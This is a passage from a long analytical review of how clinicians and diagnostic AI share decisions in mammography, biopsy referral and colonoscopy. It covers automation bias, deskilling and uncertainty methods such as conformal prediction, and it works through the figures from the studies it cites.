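In the discussion, radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. This 22% cancer rate doesn't show that the radiologists should have recalled far more of the AI's cases, because it comes from the 86 women who looked most suspicious. Cancer must be much rarer among the 1,800 they turned down. If their rate were also 22%, screening would have missed nearly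 400 cancers among them, well above the 235 it found in all five groups together.

A safer comparison includes everyone flagged. Among the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, 86 recalls led to 19 cancer diagnoses. Among the 1,858 whom a single radiologist had flagged, 263 recalls led to 9. The AI's group thus had twice as many detected cancers from a third of the recalls, so recalling more women from that group and fewer from the other would probably have been an improvement. It is hard to say how many recalls should have shifted without knowing what happened to the women who weren't recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. They also cautioned that the low recall rate in the AI's group doesn't necessarily mean radiologists mistrusted the AI. The AI may respond to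 signs that a radiologist can't easily see, and a group of radiologists looking at an apparently normal image has little to discuss.

The discussion led to the recall of 623 women whom radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. Eighteen of them had cancer, which means about 34 needless recalls for each cancer found. A hospital that automatically cleared women the AI did not flag would have missed those 18 cancers at that screening. The ratio is almost the same as in London, but doctors confirmed all 18 cancers after that same screening, while most of the 117 in London surfaced later, and some may have been impossible to find at the time.

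### Overruling an all-clear

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) provides similar figures from routine practice in Germany. It covers 461,818 examinations, 260,739 of which radiologists read with AI support. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. It also had a safety net that warned radiologists when they were about to pass an examination the AI had classified as highly suspicious.

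In the AI-supported group, 8,032 examinations went to a consensus conference although the software had tagged them as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women, biopsied 82 and found 20 cancers. That is 94 needless recalls per cancer, which looks bad, but only about three benign biopsies per cancer, which looks excellent. If a missed cancer is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, as in the earlier examples, finding the 20 cancers is worth 380 needless biopsies. Subtracting the 62 benign biopsies leaves a benefit worth 318 needless biopsies, to weigh against the harm to the 1,823 women recalled but not biopsied. Ignoring the radiologists' time, overruling the software is therefore worthwhile if a needless recall is less than about one-sixth as bad as a needless biopsy. Many people would say it is, though a woman who has waited a fortnight for her appointment might disagree.

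The software also scored the examinations of women in the comparison group, whose radiologists did not see its output. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. Closing these cases automatically would miss roughly that many cancers, in addition to any that both the software and the radiologists missed. The rate is very low because most of these women's scores are far from a threshold.

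The software's warnings about cases radiologists had read as normal had a much better yield. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two needless recalls per cancer. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The software also had an easier task, because it warned only about its most suspicious cases, while radiologists had to look for cancer among cases that appeared normal. Still, the figures suggest that a hospital may gain more from having software check the cases clinicians consider normal than from having clinicians check the cases software labels normal.

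### Reviewers who know the cases are difficult

Review in a deferral band also differs from ordinary screening because the reviewer knows that every case is doubtful. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) gives an idea of the effect. In its experiment, radiologists read 758 past examinations, exactly half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI support.

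| Reading of the same 758 examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in original screening | 64% | 96% |
| Radiologists in the experiment, without AI | 84% | 67% |
| Radiologists in the experiment, with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Radiologists flagged 34% of these examinations in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and 59% in the experiment. The images were the same, so the change came from the readers and the setting. People who expect to find cancer detect more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

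The last two rows show how misleading such an experiment can be. Radiologists with AI support found 34 more cancers than the AI alone and raised 42 more false alarms, or about 1.2 for each additional cancer. If their sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a screening population where 8 women per 1,000 have cancer, they would find 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women and raise about 109 more false alarms, or roughly 150 for each additional cancer. They would presumably be more cautious in real screening, so neither ratio should be used to predict results there.

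For women with scores around 5%, the cancer rate lies between these two settings. Reviewers may flag cases in such a band more readily than they would in a normal list. If they do, a hospital that estimated their sensitivity and specificity from ordinary screening records would draw the band in the wrong place. The hospital could check this by measuring the reviewers' accuracy once the band is in use. The London results are somewhat reassuring, because arbitrators there knew the cases were disputed and still turned most of them down.

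### Biopsy referrals for thyroid nodules

Two studies from 2026 concern biopsies. *Assessing agreement with a single-center expert consensus* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ultrasound images of thyroid nodules from community health centres in Chongqing. China grades these nodules on a scale where 4A means a 2–10% chance of malignancy and 4B a 10–50% chance. The researchers selected 80 nodules that community staff or remote specialists had graded 4A or above, excluding the most suspicious category. They then simulated a rule that sends every nodule at 4B or above for biopsy. Most of the nodules were close to this cut-off, with 53 in category 4A and 15 in 4B.

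According to the paper's text, the specialists would have sent 12 nodules for biopsy. The AI would have sent 20, including all 12, and the community staff would have missed 6 of the 12. The paper's tables instead put 17 nodules at 4B or above. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it would have sent 23, including all 17, and the community staff would have picked out 4 of the 17. On either count, the AI would have sent six to eight nodules too many for biopsy and missed none, and the community staff would have missed at least half.

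The study judged the AI against the joint opinion of three specialists who looked at the images. No pathologist examined the nodules, so the 17 are not confirmed cancers. Any disagreement with the specialists counted as an AI error, even if the AI was right. The study also did not test clinician review of the AI's referrals.

The tables allow a rough estimate of how clinician review would have changed the AI's 23 referrals. If a member of the community staff had needed to approve each one and had kept to the original grading, that person would have cancelled 13 of the 17 biopsies that the specialists wanted and at most 6 that they didn't. One of the three specialists would have cancelled few of the 17 and most of the other 6. Requiring a clinician's approval could therefore have made the referrals much worse or somewhat better, depending on who reviewed them. Rules that require review by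 a licensed professional don't specify which kind of clinician that should be, and the risk of worse referrals is greatest in small clinics, where specialists are scarce.

### Sparing young women a biopsy

*Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* (Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry, 2026) covers 254 breast lesions that a unit in Leeds biopsied between May and December 2025, all with pathology results. British clinicians grade breast ultrasound from U1 (normal) to U5 (highly suspicious). U3 is indeterminate and normally leads to biopsy. A commercial system, KOIOS DS Breast, graded still images of the same lesions without affecting anyone's care.

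At the cut-offs the researchers chose for comparison, the clinicians missed more cancers and the software raised more false alarms. With only U4 and U5 counted as positive, the clinicians missed 6 of 32 cancers and raised 2 false alarms among 222 benign lesions. The software missed one cancer and raised 54 false alarms. No woman would have come to harm from the clinicians' 6 misses, because they also sent U3 lesions for biopsy, which they needed to do to catch those cancers.

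Under the rule that Sharma and colleagues tested, a woman avoids biopsy if she is 35 or younger, the clinician grades the lesion U2 (benign) or U3 (uncertain), and the software puts it in BI-RADS category 2 (benign). Of the 151 lesions in women of that age, 87 would have been spared biopsy. All 87 were benign, and all 5 cancers would still have been biopsied. The clinicians had graded 67 of the 87 as U3, so most of the avoided biopsies were for lesions they were unsure about.

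This reverses the usual arrangement. A clinician examines every woman, and a U4 or U5 grade always leads to biopsy, whatever the software's result. The software then serves as the further test in the middle range, where its result settles cases the clinician is unsure about. It also relied on a radiologist with 18 years' experience to outline each lesion.

The absence of cancer among 87 lesions is encouraging but leaves room for a fair number of misses. If the true share of cancers among lesions that meet the rule is r, the chance of finding none in 87 is (1 − r)⁸⁷. To find the highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time, set

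(1 − r)⁸⁷ = 0.05,

which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/87), or about 3.4%. Sharma and colleagues use a stricter two-sided calculation and get 4.2%. Either figure is above the 2% BI-RADS line for biopsy. Wang and colleagues cite a malignancy rate of 2.7% for category 4A lesions in women under 35, so the data can't rule out that the spared group carries as much risk as an ordinary group of young women referred for biopsy. To bring the 3.4% down to 2%, the researchers would need 149 spared lesions in a row without a cancer.

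However, the rule did better than chance. Picking 87 of the 151 lesions at random would avoid all five cancers only about once in 80 attempts. But nobody has tested using the rule to decide who skips a biopsy. Every woman had one, and the researchers' cost estimates assume that women spared a biopsy would go home with no planned follow-up. A repeat scan after six months would reduce the saving but catch some of the missed cancers, which seems reasonable while the true rate could still be 3%.

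### A randomised comparison in colonoscopy

One randomised trial has directly compared software deciding alone with a clinician deciding with the software's help. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence versus AI Assisted Human optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, enrolled 467 patients who were having a planned colonoscopy. In one group the AI alone made an optical diagnosis, which means judging from the camera image what a pathologist would find in a polyp. In the other group an endoscopist made the diagnosis with the AI's help. According to MDedge, the trial covered polyps of 1 to 5 mm. Doctors who could diagnose tiny polyps reliably this way might remove and discard them without paying for a laboratory examination, a policy known as "resect and discard".

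Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the software alone and the software with endoscopists involved. The software alone agreed more often with pathology on when the patient should return for the next colonoscopy, so the endoscopists' involvement seems to have made decisions about follow-up intervals somewhat worse.

This trial is better evidence than a simulation because it assigned patients to the two arrangements at random. But equal accuracy is reassuring only if the accuracy is good enough, and both groups had the same weakness. In *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, a commentary on the trial, the gastroenterologist Douglas Rex points out that neither endoscopists nor any existing software can reliably tell small sessile serrated lesions, which can become cancerous, from harmless hyperplastic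 polyps. An endoscopist who has only the camera image cannot correct that error. The trial resembles review by a radiologist who has only the image and the score, and it supports the view that such review adds little.

The trial has other limits as evidence about biopsy decisions. The patients were already undergoing the invasive procedure, so an error affected the laboratory work and the date of the next colonoscopy. The trial also counted all small polyps together, without separating those for which the software's prediction was uncertain.

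Later work has moved towards combining the two opinions. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, call the benefit of AI-assisted diagnosis questionable because it has not made endoscopists more accurate. They propose skipping the laboratory only when the software and the endoscopist agree, and otherwise sending the polyp to a pathologist. Like the rule from Leeds, this treats disagreement as a sign that a case is borderline. The pathologist also has better information, because they can examine the tissue. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a broad review of AI in colonoscopy by Zivic, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2026), concludes that the evidence is still too weak to support resect and discard.

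### Averages over many experiments

Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, although it did better than people working without AI. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people outperformed the software, and worse than the software alone where the software outperformed people.

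The comparison with the better partner suits a hospital that could hand the whole task to either one. It is less useful for deciding whether to send one band of scores to a radiologist, because the partner that is better overall may not be better in that band. In London, the AI found more cancers than the first reader, but arbitrators still removed 25 of its false alarms for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. In Chongqing, the community staff were so much weaker than the software that requiring their approval would have cancelled most of its benefit. A hospital can find out which situation it is in from records of its own past cases, like those CoDoC uses.

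## How clinicians decide after an algorithm advises or withholds advice

Simulations of deferral, such as the CoDoC tests described earlier, reuse the clinician's original decision for each deferred case. They therefore assume that a radiologist who is told the software has withheld its prediction will decide as she did without an algorithm.

### An experiment with withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on 45 real patients. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient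 can have any combination of them. For each cause, the clinician estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the matching treatment.

Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw an AI score for all three causes in every patient. The other saw the same scores, but with the incorrect ones replaced by the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood that a deferral could appear whether or not the AI predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

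The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. They included a few correct ones (about 11%) because no real system would choose perfectly. A hospital can't select cases this way, but the method separates clinicians' reactions to a deferral from the software's skill at choosing when to defer. The table shows the results for those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
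|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing a wrong prediction lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding it recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

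The evidence of undertreatment is weaker than these figures suggest. Diagnostic accuracy, the prespecified main outcome, recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so comparisons with that column may partly reflect practice or fatigue. In the randomised comparison between the two AI groups, withholding a wrong prediction cut needless treatment by 14 points and left missed treatment unchanged. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that deferral relocates error rather than removing it, which is too harsh if the alternative is to show clinicians the wrong prediction.

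The table also covers only the predictions on which the AI did worst. On the other 107, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with every score shown and 83% in the group that saw some deferrals. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Withholding therefore did best, but it had help from the known diagnoses, and without them a real system would hide more correct predictions. On these figures, hiding a wrong prediction raises accuracy by about 5 points and hiding a correct one lowers it by at least 5, so withholding improves accuracy only if at least half of the hidden predictions are wrong.

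### Why a deferral might lead to missed treatment

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and therefore seemed more likely, which psychologists call availability bias.

Clinicians' earlier experience with decision support tools may also matter. Among the 181 who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. Experienced users may have learned what such software can and cannot do. But they were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups. Their experience may also not have been with AI,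 since clinical decision support includes much simpler software.

Written cases also have limits. The clinicians spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey, no patient depended on their answers, and they couldn't examine anyone or order another test. In a hospital, they might rely on the AI less because the stakes are higher, or more because they are busy.

### Deferral of a borderline biopsy

A breast algorithm often gives one score for one lesion. With no other scores on the screen, the availability explanation mostly does not apply. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which participants saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, and deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. A radiologist could still misread "deferred" as "not suspicious enough to book". She would then cancel more biopsies, including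 some that would have found cancer.

Suppose deferral lowered the sensitivity of the stronger reviewer in the earlier example by the same 11 points, from 85% to 74%, and left her specificity at 80%. Among 1,000 women with a 5% risk of cancer, she would miss 13 cancers instead of 7 or 8. The expected loss from deferring each woman would rise from 0.43 to 0.54, still well below the 0.95 from either automatic choice. But the range of risk in which deferral is worthwhile would shrink from 1.8–19.2% to 2.1–12.2%. A hospital that had set its range from old records would still defer women with a 15% risk to her, although automatic booking would be better for them.

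A message that the software could not settle a case might instead make clinicians more suspicious, just as radiologists in the reader study described earlier flagged far more examinations when half of the women had cancer. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger for biopsies.

Withholding some advice can also change how people use the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. The researchers chose at random when the AI would withhold advice, and the quality of the advice was the same in both groups. When the AI advised selectively, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of its advice, apparently because they had less of it to reconcile with their own views. Those who considered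 themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. If doctors respond similarly, a deferral band could make specialists more receptive to the software's advice on other cases and less confident staff more wary of it. However, personal finance decisions are very different from decisions about biopsies, and the participants rated their own expertise.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of anchoring, a closely related bias. A radiologist notices faint lines radiating from a lesion, a possible sign of cancer, but the AI gives the lesion a low score. She drops her concern and reports the lesion as probably benign, and a later biopsy finds an invasive cancer.

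In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how correct and incorrect advice affects radiologists' readings of mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories, which are used to decide on breast biopsies, to 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

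These results show how automation bias reduces the value of review. The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20% of the right ones. By the earlier formula, v/(c + v), their review would improve accuracy only if the software were wrong more than about half the time. For the very experienced readers, the threshold is about 28%. The test scored exact categories, so some changes would not have affected whether a woman had a biopsy. Wrong suggestions were also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, and the readers' answers did not affect anyone's care.

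More recent experiments use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues had a baseline without AI, and found that treatment accuracy fell by 12 points.

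A missing alert can mislead clinicians as much as a wrong one. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusual number of AI errors. But if the effect holds in practice, a radiologist who checks cases the software labels normal will find fewer of the cancers it missed than she would unaided.

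Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A second reader who sees the first reader's opinion may therefore be no more independent than one who sees an algorithm's score.

### Loss of skill

Relying on AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season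 could explain part of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

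| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the results for the experienced endoscopists are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had gained many months of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

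The two studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were using the software for some patients but not others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. A deferral band that withholds the score would put radiologists in the same position as the Polish endoscopists, because they would see scores for some cases but not for those they must decide alone. Even a temporary loss would therefore matter to a hospital using such a band, but the evidence for it comes from a single observational study of a different task.

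### Ways to keep the reviewer independent

Of the possible remedies, a warning attached to the advice has the best direct evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

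The trial doesn't show which of the two warnings worked. The case-by-case warning helps only when it flags recommendations that are wrong, and it would be less useful near an action threshold. If the software gave an amber light to every lesion with a risk between 2% and 19%, radiologists would see the same colour on nearly every case they reviewed.

Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the score is the most intuitive safeguard against bad advice, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it before scored 8.9 points higher. However, the AI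 was about as accurate as the doctors who used it and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial couldn't show whether recording an opinion first protects against bad advice.

Recording the doctor's opinion first also lets a hospital see what the advice changed. In the group that saw the AI second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital could likewise count how often advice improved or worsened its biopsy decisions, using pathology results where it has them. Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis had shifted towards the doctor's answers, although its instructions told it to assess the case first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the language model give its own before it receives the doctor's.

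Large screening trials have used this order successfully. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists in the AI group read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them, according to Conti and colleagues. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and interval cancers were no more common in the AI group. But the AI also determined which mammograms got a second reader, so the trial can't show how much the reading order contributed. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists and the AI read separately before any discussion.

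Hiding the score prevents reviewers from copying it. In the experiment on respiratory failure, this prevented the extra needless treatments but not the missed treatments. A hospital could also omit the deferral message by putting deferred cases on the ordinary reading list without a label. This would come closest to what the simulations assume. It would work only if radiologists saw no scores for other cases either, because a missing score would otherwise reveal the deferral. Without the message, radiologists would also lose the cue to look up an old mammogram.

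A better-worded message might help, but these studies do not compare different wordings. Jabbour and colleagues used a single message and checked that clinicians understood it, yet missed treatments still rose, so a clearer definition may not be enough. For a biopsy decision, the message could give the reason for the deferral, for example that the estimated risk and the threshold are both 5%. A radiologist would be unlikely to mistake that for an all-clear, but she might anchor on the risk estimate.

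Training has the weakest support. Planted errors still misled the physicians in the 2025 trial after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends more practical exercises, such as simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. For borderline biopsies, a hospital could build these simulations from old cases with pathology results. The cases would need to include cancers that the software had scored low, because false alarms alone would teach radiologists to cancel biopsies.

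## Can an algorithm tell which of its predictions are uncertain?

In the experiment on respiratory failure, researchers used the right answers to choose which predictions needed review. Hospital software can't do that, so developers rely on four main signals.

| Method | Sign of an uncertain case | What it guarantees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | A probability near the action threshold | Of cases scored 5%, 5% have the disease | New patients resemble those in the data behind the calibration |
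| Disagreement among models | Separately trained models give different scores | Nothing | Models disagree mostly where they are wrong |
| Conformal prediction | A list with more than one possible answer | The list contains the true answer at a stated rate, on average | Only chance separates past cases from new ones |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Data unlike the development data | Nothing about the prediction itself | Unfamiliar cases are the ones the model gets wrong |

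### Scores and disagreement

The simplest signal of uncertainty is the algorithm's own score. If the score is well calibrated, a hospital can refer predictions within a set range of the action threshold to a clinician, without any other measure of uncertainty. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a related design in which software settles the mammograms it assesses with high certainty and refers the others to a radiologist.

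Certainty can also be measured by how far a score is from 50%, rather than from the action threshold. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) measures uncertainty in yes-or-no predictions as 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the score. This equals 1 at a score of 50% and falls to 0 at either end. The lesion with a 5% chance of cancer gets 1 − 2(0.45) = 0.1, or close to certain. That is reasonable if the aim is to know whether "no cancer" is the right answer, since it is right 19 times in 20. But a hospital that defers only cases scored near 50% would not send this woman to a radiologist, even if her score is exactly at a 5% threshold for biopsy.

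Many models are also more confident than their accuracy supports. Tang and Chen point out that underconfidence is a problem too, because the software then escalates cases it could have handled. Confidence matches accuracy even less well in models that write their answers as text. These models calculate the probability of the next piece of text, not of a diagnosis, and the studies Tang and Chen review found that their reported confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Tang and Chen's own system instead assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers, which cut one measure of calibration error at least ninefold in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. Each test had 200 cases or fewer, and they don't claim that the system is ready for clinics.

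A developer might measure disagreement between networks by training ten of them on the same images from different random starting points, then running each new image through all ten. Scores ranging from 1% to 15% for one lesion would suggest that the training data isn't enough to determine its risk. But networks trained on the same images can also agree on a wrong answer. According to *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), such methods have not consistently done better than the confidence score of a single network.

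### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers. In a simple version, the hospital takes past cases with known diagnoses and notes the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis in each. It then finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. If the cut-off is 30%, the software lists every diagnosis to which it gives a new patient at least a 30% probability. Writing C(X) for the list, Y for the true answer and α for the accepted error rate, the guarantee is

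P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer. The past and new cases must be exchangeable, however, meaning that only chance determines which group a case falls in.

A hospital might let software act on lists with one answer and defer the rest. But the guarantee means very little for a biopsy decision, which has only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of software that outputs "both" for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. Its lists include the right answer 90% of the time, which meets a 90% guarantee, yet every list with one answer is wrong. Rare diseases are also a problem. Where 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, software that outputs "no cancer" for everyone is right 99.2% of the time. Even for lesions that all have a 5% risk, "no cancer" satisfies a 95% guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't account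 for how much worse one error is than the other.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied the method to seven kinds of skin lesion, the lists included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanomas. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, had software name the organ in 17,778 test images from abdominal CT scans. A standard version of the method met its 90% target overall, at 93%. But it gave more than one answer for only 10 images, and just 6 of those 10 lists contained the right organ. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would have missed this failure. An adjusted version gave longer lists for 1,244 images, and at least 94% of those lists contained the right organ. On images of colon tissue,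 the adjusted version still fell to 88% in its worst group. The size of the standard version's failure may not be the same in a clinic, because it was measured on only 10 images and all the images were tiny.

Mehrtens and colleagues advise against using conformal prediction to choose which cases to automate. They prefer a form of selective prediction that sets a cut-off on the model's confidence, so that accuracy above the cut-off reaches a stated level with a stated probability. This method needs a lot of data, and in their tests on tissue images it could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 past cases than with 1,000.

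Exchangeability can fail when software moves to another hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue images from three clinics and tested them on two others, where the lists no longer met the guarantee. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. The guarantee can also fail if the disease becomes more or less common, even if the images look the same. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* adds that with limited calibration data, the observed rate can fall below the stated one.

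The guarantee may not hold after a distribution shift, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also notes, so a hospital would want a warning when the patients or equipment in the clinic differ from those used to develop the model. Tests for unfamiliar inputs compare a batch of new cases with the old ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried two such tests on tables of data from around the COVID-19 pandemic. Both raised an alarm for every task, but the share of lists containing the right answer, which should have been about 90%, ranged from 12% to 100%. Such an alarm is a good reason to check results, but it doesn't show how much worse the predictions have become, if at all.

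### Uncertainty measures compared with learned deferral

Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learning-to-defer methods with five uncertainty measures, which need only a cut-off, on 101,442 photographs of the retina. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually damages the nerve fibres of the eye. As each method deferred more images, they tracked its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the rest. This figure should rise if a method defers the right images.

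On ordinary test images, it rose for three of the uncertainty measures, including the simple score-based one. It fell for a fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer varies. The learned methods chose well at first, but one got worse after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

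The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise to them. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two of the uncertainty measures still worked as intended, and one of the learned methods consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. SWAG performed best overall. It samples many slightly different versions of a trained network and measures how much their predictions vary. Finally, they tried photographs from a camera absent from the training data. No model classified these acceptably, so the researchers didn't test deferral on them.

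The results favour uncertainty measures, but the study covers only one dataset and two learned methods. It also scored only the images left to the software, so it can't show whether a clinician would have done better on the deferred ones. Most of the uncertainty values were close to zero, so a tiny change in the cut-off could defer every image. Most of the classifiers found only about half of the glaucoma cases when they deferred nothing.

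### The same score after surgery or a biopsy

A score can be well founded for most patients but misleading for an easily identified group. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists use Transpara, which rates each examination low, intermediate or elevated. About a fifth of the women had had breast surgery or had a clip in the breast, a small marker that doctors leave at a biopsy site.

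Among examinations rated elevated, radiologists found 136 cancers per 1,000 in women with neither surgery nor a clip, and about 49 per 1,000 in each of the other two groups. The table shows what would happen if a hospital booked a biopsy for every elevated rating. It includes one cancer in the surgery group that doctors diagnosed after a negative screen.

| Group | Rated elevated | With cancer | Needless bookings | Needless bookings per cancer | Needless bookings per 1,000 screened |
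|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 595 of 19,287 | 81 | 514 | 6 | 27 |
| Earlier surgery | 165 of 2,647 | 9 | 156 | 17 | 59 |
| Clip only | 162 of 2,493 | 8 | 154 | 19 | 62 |

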